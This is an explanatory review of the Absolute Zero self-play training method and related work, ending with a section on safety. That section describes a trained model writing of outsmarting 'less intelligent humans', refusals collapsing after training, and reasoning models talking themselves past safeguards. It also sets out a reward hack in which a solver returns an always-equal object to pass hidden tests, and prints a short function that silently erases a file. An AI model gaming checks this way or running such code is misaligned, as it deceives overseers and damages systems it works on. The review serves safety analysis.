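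Researchers still disagree about what the random rewards do. Chandak and colleagues criticised *Spurious Rewards*, among other papers, for comparing trained models with starting scores that were too low. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. This explanation fits the contamination evidence described earlier.

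Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with both explanations. They calculated that the clip's bias is too small to teach the model anything directly, although it does make the model's output less varied. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model, and so concluded that memorised Qwen answers can't fully explain the gains. But they cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

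*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave a partly trained OLMo-2 model an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of a problem, and rewarded its responses by coin toss. After 500 steps, its accuracy on real problems had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both among AZR's base models.

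The instruction alone apparently made the model behave as if it were solving mathematics problems, and some of the random updates made that behaviour last. The model must already have had most of the ability it showed at the end. A gain of several points after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of new reasoning, even when the rewards are correct.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. It also notes that the gains from random rewards in *Spurious Rewards* largely disappeared on AIME 2025. AZR's gains held up on that exam, as described earlier. This is the best reason to think its correct rewards taught the models something random rewards would not have.

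A simple, direct test would be to run AZR with the same prompts and Python problems but reward the solver by coin toss. None of the ablations does this, and all of them keep Python's correct answers. If the general 7B model still rose well above 39.8, much of the improvement would come from practice in writing out answers rather than from feedback about which ones were right.

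## Does the loop keep improving a model, and does it work beyond code?

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues write that the loop "can be repeated indefinitely", but they stopped their runs after 500 steps. On tests close to AZR's own problems, the 7B and 14B coder models were still improving at that point, while the 3B model had plateaued after about 200 steps.

The researchers give no cause for the plateau. A small model may have fewer useful problems within its reach, so it soon masters those and keeps failing the rest. The larger models' continued gains on these tests may not mean equal gains in coding and mathematics, because Zhao and colleagues found that the scores didn't perfectly track each other.

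Five hundred steps is short for a method meant to replace human-written problems. The evidence on longer runs comes from other systems built on the same plan, and most of them stopped improving, for several reasons.

### Running out of new problems

Pu and colleagues ran their Python loop for up to 700 steps with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters. The validity test prevented a collapse, as described earlier, but it didn't keep the model improving. When Python supplied the correct answers for both roles, training went through three phases:

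| Steps | Progress | Main source of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–160 | Rapid | New problems |
| 160–440 | Slower | Stored problems |
| After 440 | None | Stored problems, by then exhausted |

Late in a run with the strict validity test, fewer than 1% of the proposals entered the training pool. The paper's settings imply 128 proposals per step, so the solver got about one new problem at each step.

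One might expect a looser test to let in more problems and delay the stall. Pu and colleagues tried this in a version that rewarded the solver for agreeing with its own other answers:

| Share of failing programs let through | Accuracy at predicting outputs, late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

Looser validity tests enlarged the pool only after training had collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the shortage came from the narrow range of difficulty that suits the solver, not from the tests.

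They also trained a model with a strict test for 150 steps, then with one that let 5% of failing programs through. At step 500 that model scored 48.1%, compared with 68.6% with the strict test throughout. Oddly, the same 5% did almost no harm when it applied from the start. Results may vary a lot from run to run, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

AZR, which stores every valid problem, wouldn't run short in quite the same way. Its solver would instead practise more and more on problems that it always or never solves. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time. That would probably help, but the method would no longer be zero-data.

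Repetition can cause a shortage of distinct questions even when the proposer seems productive. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) penalizes repetition by grouping the questions in a batch by overlapping wording and reducing each question's reward in proportion to the size of its group. If a fifth of the batch is worded alike, each of those questions loses 0.2 from a maximum reward of 1. Without the penalty, a 4B model's average mathematics score fell from 49.07 to 45.76.

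*R-Diverse* (2026) argues that penalties of this kind produce a "diversity illusion". They compare only questions in the same batch, so the proposer can return to an old set of questions a few rounds later. They also compare wording rather than the skill a question requires. For example, a question about two trains and one about two pipes filling a tank may share hardly any words, yet both need the same equation about rates. AZR's edit distance also misses shared skills, but AZR draws examples from the whole run, which should help keep the proposer from returning to old questions.

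Writing all the problems in advance seems to make repetition worse. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a model only a topic and had it write and answer its own questions. In one comparison, the model wrote 6,400 arithmetic questions before training began, 16 at a time, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. Those questions were less varied than the ones it wrote one by one during training, and the solver learned less from them. This is some evidence that keeping the proposer in the loop helps, which AZR's ablations left uncertain. But the model was also prompted differently for the two sets, so the timing may not explain the whole difference.

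### Harder problems that teach nothing

In the theorem-proving experiment by Bailey and colleagues, practice theorems started becoming long and convoluted after the models had generated about 4 million responses. A full AZR run generates at most 960,000, so AZR may have stopped well before this problem could appear, although the two systems are too different for an exact comparison.

Bailey and colleagues gave a 7B prover 3,323 target theorems, with eight attempts at each in every round. In their full system, the proposer looks at a target that the prover hasn't solved and writes a simpler, related theorem. The Guide, which is the copy of the starting model mentioned earlier, then scores that theorem. The team removed parts of this system to see which ones mattered:

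| Version | Result on the target theorems |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the targets alone | About 60% solved |
| Proposer sees no targets, and no Guide | No better than the targets alone |
| Proposer sees targets but never learns | Better than the targets alone, but worse than the two versions below |
| Proposer sees targets and learns, but no Guide | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Full system | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% |

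The second version is the closest to AZR, because only the success rate guides its proposer. That proposer wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help with the targets. AZR's problems clearly did help, since its models improved on outside tests. One likely reason for the difference is that Bailey and colleagues began with a model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning in Lean, whereas AZR began with base models that could still improve easily.

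The ceilings come from fitting a curve to the share of targets solved at least once:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the number of responses so far, $R_0$ is the share solved at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. At $C=C_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half of its eventual progress, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula always has a ceiling, so we can't learn from a good fit whether some loop could improve without limit. Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, so the Guide's gain of 1.6 points is modest, and showing the proposer what the prover couldn't yet do produced a larger gain.

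In the version whose proposer never learned, the prover soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote, and the supply of useful ones shrank. In AZR, an untrained proposer still changes along with the solver, and leaving it untrained lowered performance by only 1.4 points. But training the proposer may matter more as a run gets longer.

Training can also stall when the solver becomes too predictable. If it gives nearly the same answer every time, its eight attempts at a problem are all correct or all wrong, and the proposer gets no reward either way. This happened when Bailey and colleagues trained the prover with CISPO, a method that, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. Success rates clustered at 0% and 100%, the proposer stopped learning, and the system ended up no better than CISPO alone. They avoided this by training the prover only on correct answers to problems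 it solved at most half the time.

AZR's outputs also become more predictable during training, so in a long enough run its proposer might run out of new problems in the same way, though nobody has shown this.

### When the answer key is wrong

AZR gets its answers by running code, so they don't get worse as the problems get harder, but R-Zero's answers do because they come from majority votes. Huang and colleagues have R-Zero's solver answer each question ten times. Before the penalty for repetition, the proposer's reward is highest when half of the answers agree with the most common one. Chae and colleagues tested a similar alternative reward in AZR.

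The average mathematics scores rose quickly, and then fell:

| Model | Start | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The larger models took longer to decline, which fits the early plateau of AZR's 3B model. But all three ended below their best scores, and R-Zero's main results come from step 45, where the 4B model peaked.

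Over the same period, the answer keys got worse. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the majority answers with GPT-4o's. The share that matched fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. They treated GPT-4o as always right, but many of R-Zero's later questions are invalid and have no right answer.

The reward itself helps to explain the decline. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, and the solver gives the right one with probability $p$. With nine independent attempts (to avoid ties), the majority is right with these probabilities:

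| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 27% |

R-Zero uses a vote as its answer key, which is very reliable on easy questions but poor on questions where the vote splits evenly. It rewards its proposer most for evenly split questions, so a proposer that gets better at earning this reward pushes training towards questions with the least reliable answers.

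Chengsong Huang, the paper's first author, acknowledged to VentureBeat that this is a fundamental problem for models that train themselves. But bad keys may not be the only cause of the falling scores. The biggest gains came in the first round, when about a fifth of the keys were already wrong, so a model can learn from an imperfect key for a while.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* includes an example of how a model could learn an error. At step 20 the proposer asks for $384\div(52\times2)+7^3-111$. The solver correctly finds that $384\div104$ is about 3.69, then drops the decimals for no stated reason and answers 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of the solver's attempts drop the decimals, the vote marks 235 as correct and training reinforces the mistake. Chen and colleagues accept that their method can't correct this kind of error without outside help.

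Pu and colleagues separated the effect of bad answer keys from that of ambiguous problems. They built a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole number as its answer. The starting model got about 53% of test problems right. Without the validity test, models that learned from true answers stayed near that level, at 50% and 58%, while models that learned from agreement fell to 38% and 18%. Learning from agreement was therefore enough to cause a collapse, even when no problem was ambiguous. With the validity test, agreement worked about as well as true answers, so it can be safe to learn from agreement if something else keeps bad problems out.

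### Mathematics without an executor

When Huang and colleagues trained R-Zero and AZR from the same base models, R-Zero did better in mathematics despite its unreliable answers.

| Base model | Maths: before | Maths: AZR | Maths: R-Zero | General: before | General: AZR | General: R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 46.4 | 49.9 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.6 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 32.0 | 34.4 | 34.5 |
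| OctoThinker 3B | 26.6 | 27.2 | 29.3 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| OctoThinker 8B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 11.7 | 18.4 | 23.0 |

R-Zero practised on mathematics questions and AZR on Python, so the mathematics tests favoured R-Zero. AZR still did better on both AIME exams with the 8B Qwen model. Over a short training run, practising on problems that resemble the test may matter more than having the right answer to every problem.

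The table also gives another, independent reason to doubt that AZR works equally well on every family of models. AZR raised mathematics scores by about 4 points on the Qwen models but by less than 1 on the OctoThinker models, which matches the weak result that Zhao and colleagues got with Llama.

R-Zero also helped as preparation for training on human-labelled problems. A 4B model averaged 48.99 when trained only on those problems and 51.34 when it went through two rounds of R-Zero first.

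Chen and colleagues use a blunter reward than either system. Their solver makes four attempts, and the proposer earns 1 if some but not all of them agree with the most common answer, and 0 if all of them agree or all differ. A question that splits the attempts three to one earns as much as one that splits them two to two. To find out how much of the improvement was just better formatting, they also trained a version that rewarded the solver only for using the right format:

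| Test | Before | Format reward only | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain in multiplication needed the vote, while about 70% of the gain in algebra came with the format reward alone. All the trained scores are the best reached in 100 steps, averaged over three runs, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance.

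For programming, Chen and colleagues had the proposer write five tests with each problem and rewarded the solver for the share of tests its program passed. The score on a set of contest problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%. As in AZR, a computer runs the solver's program, but here the proposer supplies the expected outputs instead of Python. If the proposer gets one wrong, a correct program loses reward.

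*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) addresses another weakness of tests, which is that they cover only some cases. A faulty program can pass them all, and training on such programs can carry the error into later rounds. The paper replaces tests with formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a precise specification. Its model kept improving from round to round and did much better than one trained only on the starting problems. This method requires a person or the proposer to write a specification that captures the intended task.

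### Documents and real software

Answers can also come from existing text. In *SPICE* (2025), the proposer writes questions based on documents from a large collection, which supply both the subject and the answer. The researchers gave questions from successive versions of the proposer, the last from step 640, to one fixed solver saved at step 200. The solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35%, so the questions were still getting harder well beyond the length of an AZR run.

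That test doesn't rule out faulty questions, which would also lower a fixed solver's success rate, as R-Zero's did. The proposer can still misread a document. The documents do seem to help, since the score dropped to 40.7% without them. The solver also improved more slowly when the proposer didn't learn.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* also relies on running code, but uses real software instead of short functions. One model again plays both roles. As the proposer, it receives a working codebase and introduces a bug, and an automatic check runs the code to confirm that the bug exists and can be reproduced. As the solver, it tries to repair the bug, and tests check whether the repair works. When a repair fails, the broken result can become a new, more complicated bug for another attempt.

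The proposer's reward combines the check on the bug with the solver's results, much as AZR's reward combines validity and difficulty. The codebase also adds variety that a proposer starting from almost nothing would struggle to invent, but that variety comes from code people wrote. The proposer could still make bugs hard by obscuring the code, as described earlier.

### Search and open-ended writing

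Search agents, which look up information over several steps, are a natural next case because many of their questions have short factual answers. *Search Self-play* (2025) gives the proposer a known answer, and the proposer searches for material and writes a question that leads to that answer. To show that the question makes sense, the solver must be able to reach the answer when given the retrieved documents. The solver then has to answer the question by doing its own search, and the proposer scores higher when the solver fails. The correct answer is known from the start, but the method needs an existing collection of answers.

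*Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents without collected questions and answers, and they match or exceed strong agents trained with supervision. According to the paper, earlier loops do poorly at search because they lack varied data and tools, and because training on searches with many steps takes a lot of compute. *LongZero* (2026) extends training without outside data to reasoning over long texts. All of these tasks still have short answers that can be judged right or wrong.

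Creative writing is a harder case because no document or test contains the correct poem, and ten poems on the same subject won't agree the way ten attempts at a sum may. Huang and colleagues name creative writing and dialogue as tasks that R-Zero can't easily handle. It is also unclear what difficulty would mean for such tasks, since a success rate requires some way to count successes.

Developers are still trying to extend the loop beyond code. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the usual two roles. A learned judge can at least compare two poems, but it brings back the danger that Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid, which is that the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly scores highly. This is a serious drawback for a loop that runs for a long time, because the model has many more chances to find such a weakness and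 the proposer can steer towards subjects where exploiting it raises the reward.

### Could this lead to superintelligence?

Zilong Zheng told Wired that a future version of the approach, one that works on much more than code, could be a way to reach superintelligence. *Absolute Zero* also presents the method as a step towards models that reach superhuman reasoning by themselves.

A reasonable argument for this hope is that Python can check an answer that no person knows. Deduction may not lead very far, since a model that mastered it would only match the interpreter. But an abduction problem can express any puzzle whose solution a program can recognise, including puzzles that nobody has solved, so the check would still work if the solver became better than every human.

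Bailey and colleagues report the most encouraging result. After 6.3 million responses, their 7B prover had solved more of the target theorems than a 671B model from the same family solved with four attempts at each theorem. The full system also eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, which suggests that self-set problems can help a model solve theorems it would otherwise miss.

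The comparison with the larger model is less dramatic than it sounds, because the small model used about 1,900 responses per target, including its practice, while the large one used four. The full system also used twice as many responses as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and it relied on a list of theorems drawn from existing mathematics problems to identify relevant practice.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) says that self-play works "remarkably well" where a program can verify the results. It also describes collapse as the default outcome when bad problems get through or the reward stops reflecting reality. Many of the methods that have helped so far use something from outside the loop, such as target theorems, documents, real codebases or known answers. These methods are still useful, but their reliance on outside material weakens the idea that a model needs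 only itself and a computer to improve.

The evidence from AZR in particular falls far short of showing that the loop could lead to superintelligence. Its runs were short, its models were small, and the trained models show no clear sign of solving problems that were out of reach for the base model. The main reason to expect more is that larger models tended to gain more, but Zhao and colleagues leave how the gains grow with scale to future work.

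## What safety problems does the loop raise?

At step 132 of training, the Llama 3.1 8B version of AZR wrote a plan for a new problem: a ludicrously convoluted Python function that would keep machine-learning models "such as Snippi" guessing. The model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and added, "This is for the brains behind the future." Zhao and colleagues call this output the "uh-oh moment".

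### Two readings of the "uh-oh moment"

The worrying reading is that the model had started to treat people as opponents. Nobody had asked it to rank humans by intelligence, and the proposer's instructions mention only a "test subject". The loop also rewards the proposer for problems that the solver often fails, which might encourage this kind of language. If this proposal earned a higher reward than usual, training also made the wording of the plan slightly more likely. *Absolute Zero* doesn't include the program that followed or its reward, so we can't tell whether training made that wording more or less likely.

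The innocent explanation is that the model was following instructions. It had been told to write a puzzle hard enough to serve as an IQ test, and anyone who writes such a puzzle is trying to outsmart the people who attempt it. The passage also reads like an order ("Design an absolutely ludicrous...") and mentions "your peers", as if the model were restating its instructions in a more excitable style rather than describing its own aims. The same model made up the word "codecandide" while tracing a short program, so its odd wording here may not reveal much about its intent.

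The innocent reading seems much more likely. The plan contains nothing beyond writing a puzzle, and by step 132 the model had written about 25,000 proposals, so a few were likely to be strange. Zhao and colleagues mention several worrying passages from the Llama model but print only this one and don't say how many they found. They also don't report how often the untrained Llama model writes such passages when given the same prompt. Without that comparison, the example shows that AZR can reinforce or ignore alarming text, but not that the loop caused it.

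### Safety tests before and after training

There is better evidence that AZR training makes models less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four of the released AZR models and their base models by making harmful requests directly, with no tricks to get around a refusal. (This is a different team from the one behind *Spurious Rewards*.)

Three of the tests, HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000), measure the share of responses that another language model judges safe. The fourth, RedCode-Gen, has 160 requests for malicious software and measures how often the model clearly refuses.

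| Base model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 general, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 general, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All fourteen scores fell. Some of the drops on the smaller tests could be due to chance, since the difference between two HarmBench scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points. On SALAD-Bench the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the drops of 6 to 9 points there are too large to be due to the choice of questions.

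The most striking result is on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coder model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one. Irrelevant or broken code also counts as a failure to refuse, so the other 159 responses were not necessarily working malware.

Shao and colleagues also trained the two 7B models with AZR themselves for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually during training.

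Their suggestion that safety training is often shallow and easily worn away by later training doesn't fit these models very well, because the models started as base models, before the stage at which developers usually teach a model to refuse. Some of the base models' "safe" answers may have been too muddled to help anyone. The tests used Qwen's chat template, which, as described earlier, sharply lowered the general 7B base model's mathematics score. If AZR made the models more coherent, their safety scores could fall even if they were no more willing to help with harmful requests. Greater coherence is a weaker explanation for the disappearance of clear refusals on RedCode-Gen.

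### Harmless problems, less safe models

The training problems don't seem to be the cause. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from a run with the 7B coder model and found ordinary coding tasks with no explicitly harmful content.

They then fine-tuned the original model to imitate the correct solutions from that run. This lowered its HarmBench score from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas AZR had lowered it to 63.5%. They conclude that the pressure to optimise may be a main cause of the decline. But imitation is also optimisation, so the experiment doesn't isolate that pressure. It does show that training on harmless material can lower the score more through fine-tuning than through AZR's reinforcement learning.

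The team also tried to restore the general 7B model's safety with 1,000 examples from an outside safety dataset. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. That is 13 more safe answers out of 400, which could be chance. The fix also requires the kind of outside data that AZR was designed to avoid.

SEAgent, another self-training system, showed a similar decline in safety. It operates a computer and practises on tasks that become harder as it improves. After training, it completed something unsafe in 55.3% of 140 safety cases, up from 39.5%. Part of the rise may reflect greater capability, since a more capable agent can complete more tasks, including unsafe ones. But a language model that judged the agent's intentions also found them less safe in most categories, and SEAgent carried out some harmful instructions it had refused before training.

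### Does ordinary RLVR have the same effect?

Reasoning training can make models less safe even when they don't invent their own problems. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after harmless reasoning training, models sometimes reasoned their way around their safeguards, even when the user hadn't tried to trick them. The models had become more compliant in general, and their reasoning made requests seem less harmful. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that reasoning training raised one model's harmfulness score from 16.7 to 60.4. However, reasoning training can include imitating worked solutions, so these results don't show what RLVR does by itself.

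*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) tested RLVR and concluded that it maintains a model's safety guardrails. The tests used a prompt that asked the model to think step by step, with no system message that might discourage harmful answers.

These findings may be compatible. In the models that Chae and colleagues measured, instruction tuning had changed nearly all of the parameters, AZR about half, and ordinary RLVR less than 6%. If safety declines as more parameters change, fine-tuning should do the most damage and ordinary RLVR the least. This is only a guess, because the experiments used different models and tests, and Shao and colleagues did not test an ordinary RLVR model. A good check would be to run HarmBench on AceCoder, which started from the same 7B coder model as AZR but learned from human-made problems.

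### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

AZR's reward has no term for honesty, so the solver that changed two correct outputs to match its own faulty arithmetic would still have received the full reward.

The reward has no term for harm. A program that sorts a list of names gives the same output whether the names belong to wedding guests or intended victims. More importantly, every problem calls for an answer, and AZR scores a refusal as either a wrong answer (−0.5) or a formatting error (−1). The model practises answering thousands of times and never gets a reward for declining, which may help explain the fall in refusals on RedCode-Gen.

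Researchers can add a reward for safety, but it can't come from running Python code. *AlphaAlign* (2025) starts with prompts already labelled harmful or harmless and rewards the model for refusing only the harmful ones. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses a safety verifier to judge the final response and gives a reward only if the response is both safe and suitably helpful. Without the helpfulness condition, a model could get the full reward by refusing everything. Both methods need labels or a verifier from outside the loop to determine what is harmful.

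Self-play can also train a model to be safer. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) does this with three roles, but notes that balancing safety with usefulness "remains challenging". In *Safety Tax*, one safety dataset lowered the harmfulness score by 59.6 points and another by 29.1, but the training also made the model worse at reasoning. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, however, a small amount of training in safety reasoning largely solved the safety problem without that loss. The loss in reasoning ability may depend on the kind of safety data used.

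### Problems that nobody chose

In ordinary RLVR, people can inspect the problems before training starts. A team could read through the 8,500 problems SimpleRL-Zoo used. AZR can write 96,000 proposals in a run, and each update affects what it proposes next, so nobody can review them all in advance. Shao and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to intervene, for example by adding safety examples to the training data.

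People can still read the problems afterwards, because AZR stores the valid ones and Zhao and colleagues released their training logs. But reading them may not reveal a safety problem, since those Shao and colleagues examined looked harmless and the model still became less safe. Developers therefore need to test the model as well as check the data.

Shao and colleagues recommend safety-testing each modified version of a self-training system before using it, and keeping earlier versions to return to if it fails. Developers could do this with AZR every 10 steps, but the test would have to be large enough to detect a slow decline, which is hard to spot with HarmBench because its scores have a standard error of about 2.4 points. With 2,000 requests, the standard error would be about 1 point. Ten training steps produce up to 19,200 responses, so a test of that size would add roughly a tenth to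 the number the model has to generate.

Another option is to give people back some control over the problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) presents R-Few, which uses a small amount of human guidance to keep self-play from drifting or becoming repetitive. R-Few is meant to improve learning, not safety, but the same approach would let developers influence what a model practises.

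### Running code that nobody has read

AZR also runs tens of thousands of programs that no person has checked. With small models, accidents are more likely than deliberate attacks. A program might use up all the memory or overwrite a file that the training run needs.

The list of banned modules gives little protection. *Absolute Zero* names `shutil`, which can delete whole folders, as an example of a restricted package, but the printed list doesn't include it. A program can also do damage without importing any module:

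```
def f(name):
    open(name, "w").close()
    return len(name)
```

This function erases the contents of the file called `name` and returns the length of the name. It runs without an error, uses nothing on the list and gives the same output twice, so it would pass all three validity tests as printed. The proposer's prompt includes an instruction to avoid file operations, but the model may not follow it.

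The paper also describes running each program before checking it for banned modules. If the software follows that order, a dangerous program could do damage before AZR rejects it. The ban applies only to proposed programs, although the solver also writes programs when it answers induction problems.

Those answers create another risk, because the check printed in the paper runs the solver's program and compares its outputs in the same environment. Python lets a program define an object that counts as equal to anything. If the solver's program returned such an object, it would pass every hidden test even though the solver hadn't found the rule. Zhao and colleagues report no such case, and the released code may prevent it.

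The AZR researchers used parts of an existing Python executor from the QwQ project in their experiments, but they recommend that others use a separate service such as E2B, which runs code in an isolated environment. Shao and colleagues likewise call for strict isolation, with hard limits on processing, memory, network access and files. Isolation would protect the computer, but a program could still fool the answer check if the two ran together. To prevent that, the isolated environment should return only plain values, and AZR should compare them outside it.

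### What the developers left undone

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't work out how to keep a system of self-improving parts safe. They write that the method reduces the need for people to prepare problems but "still necessitates oversight due to lingering safety concerns". They don't say who should provide that oversight or what should prompt someone to stop a run. They also report no tests of how the trained models respond to harmful requests, and they leave safety-aware training to future work.
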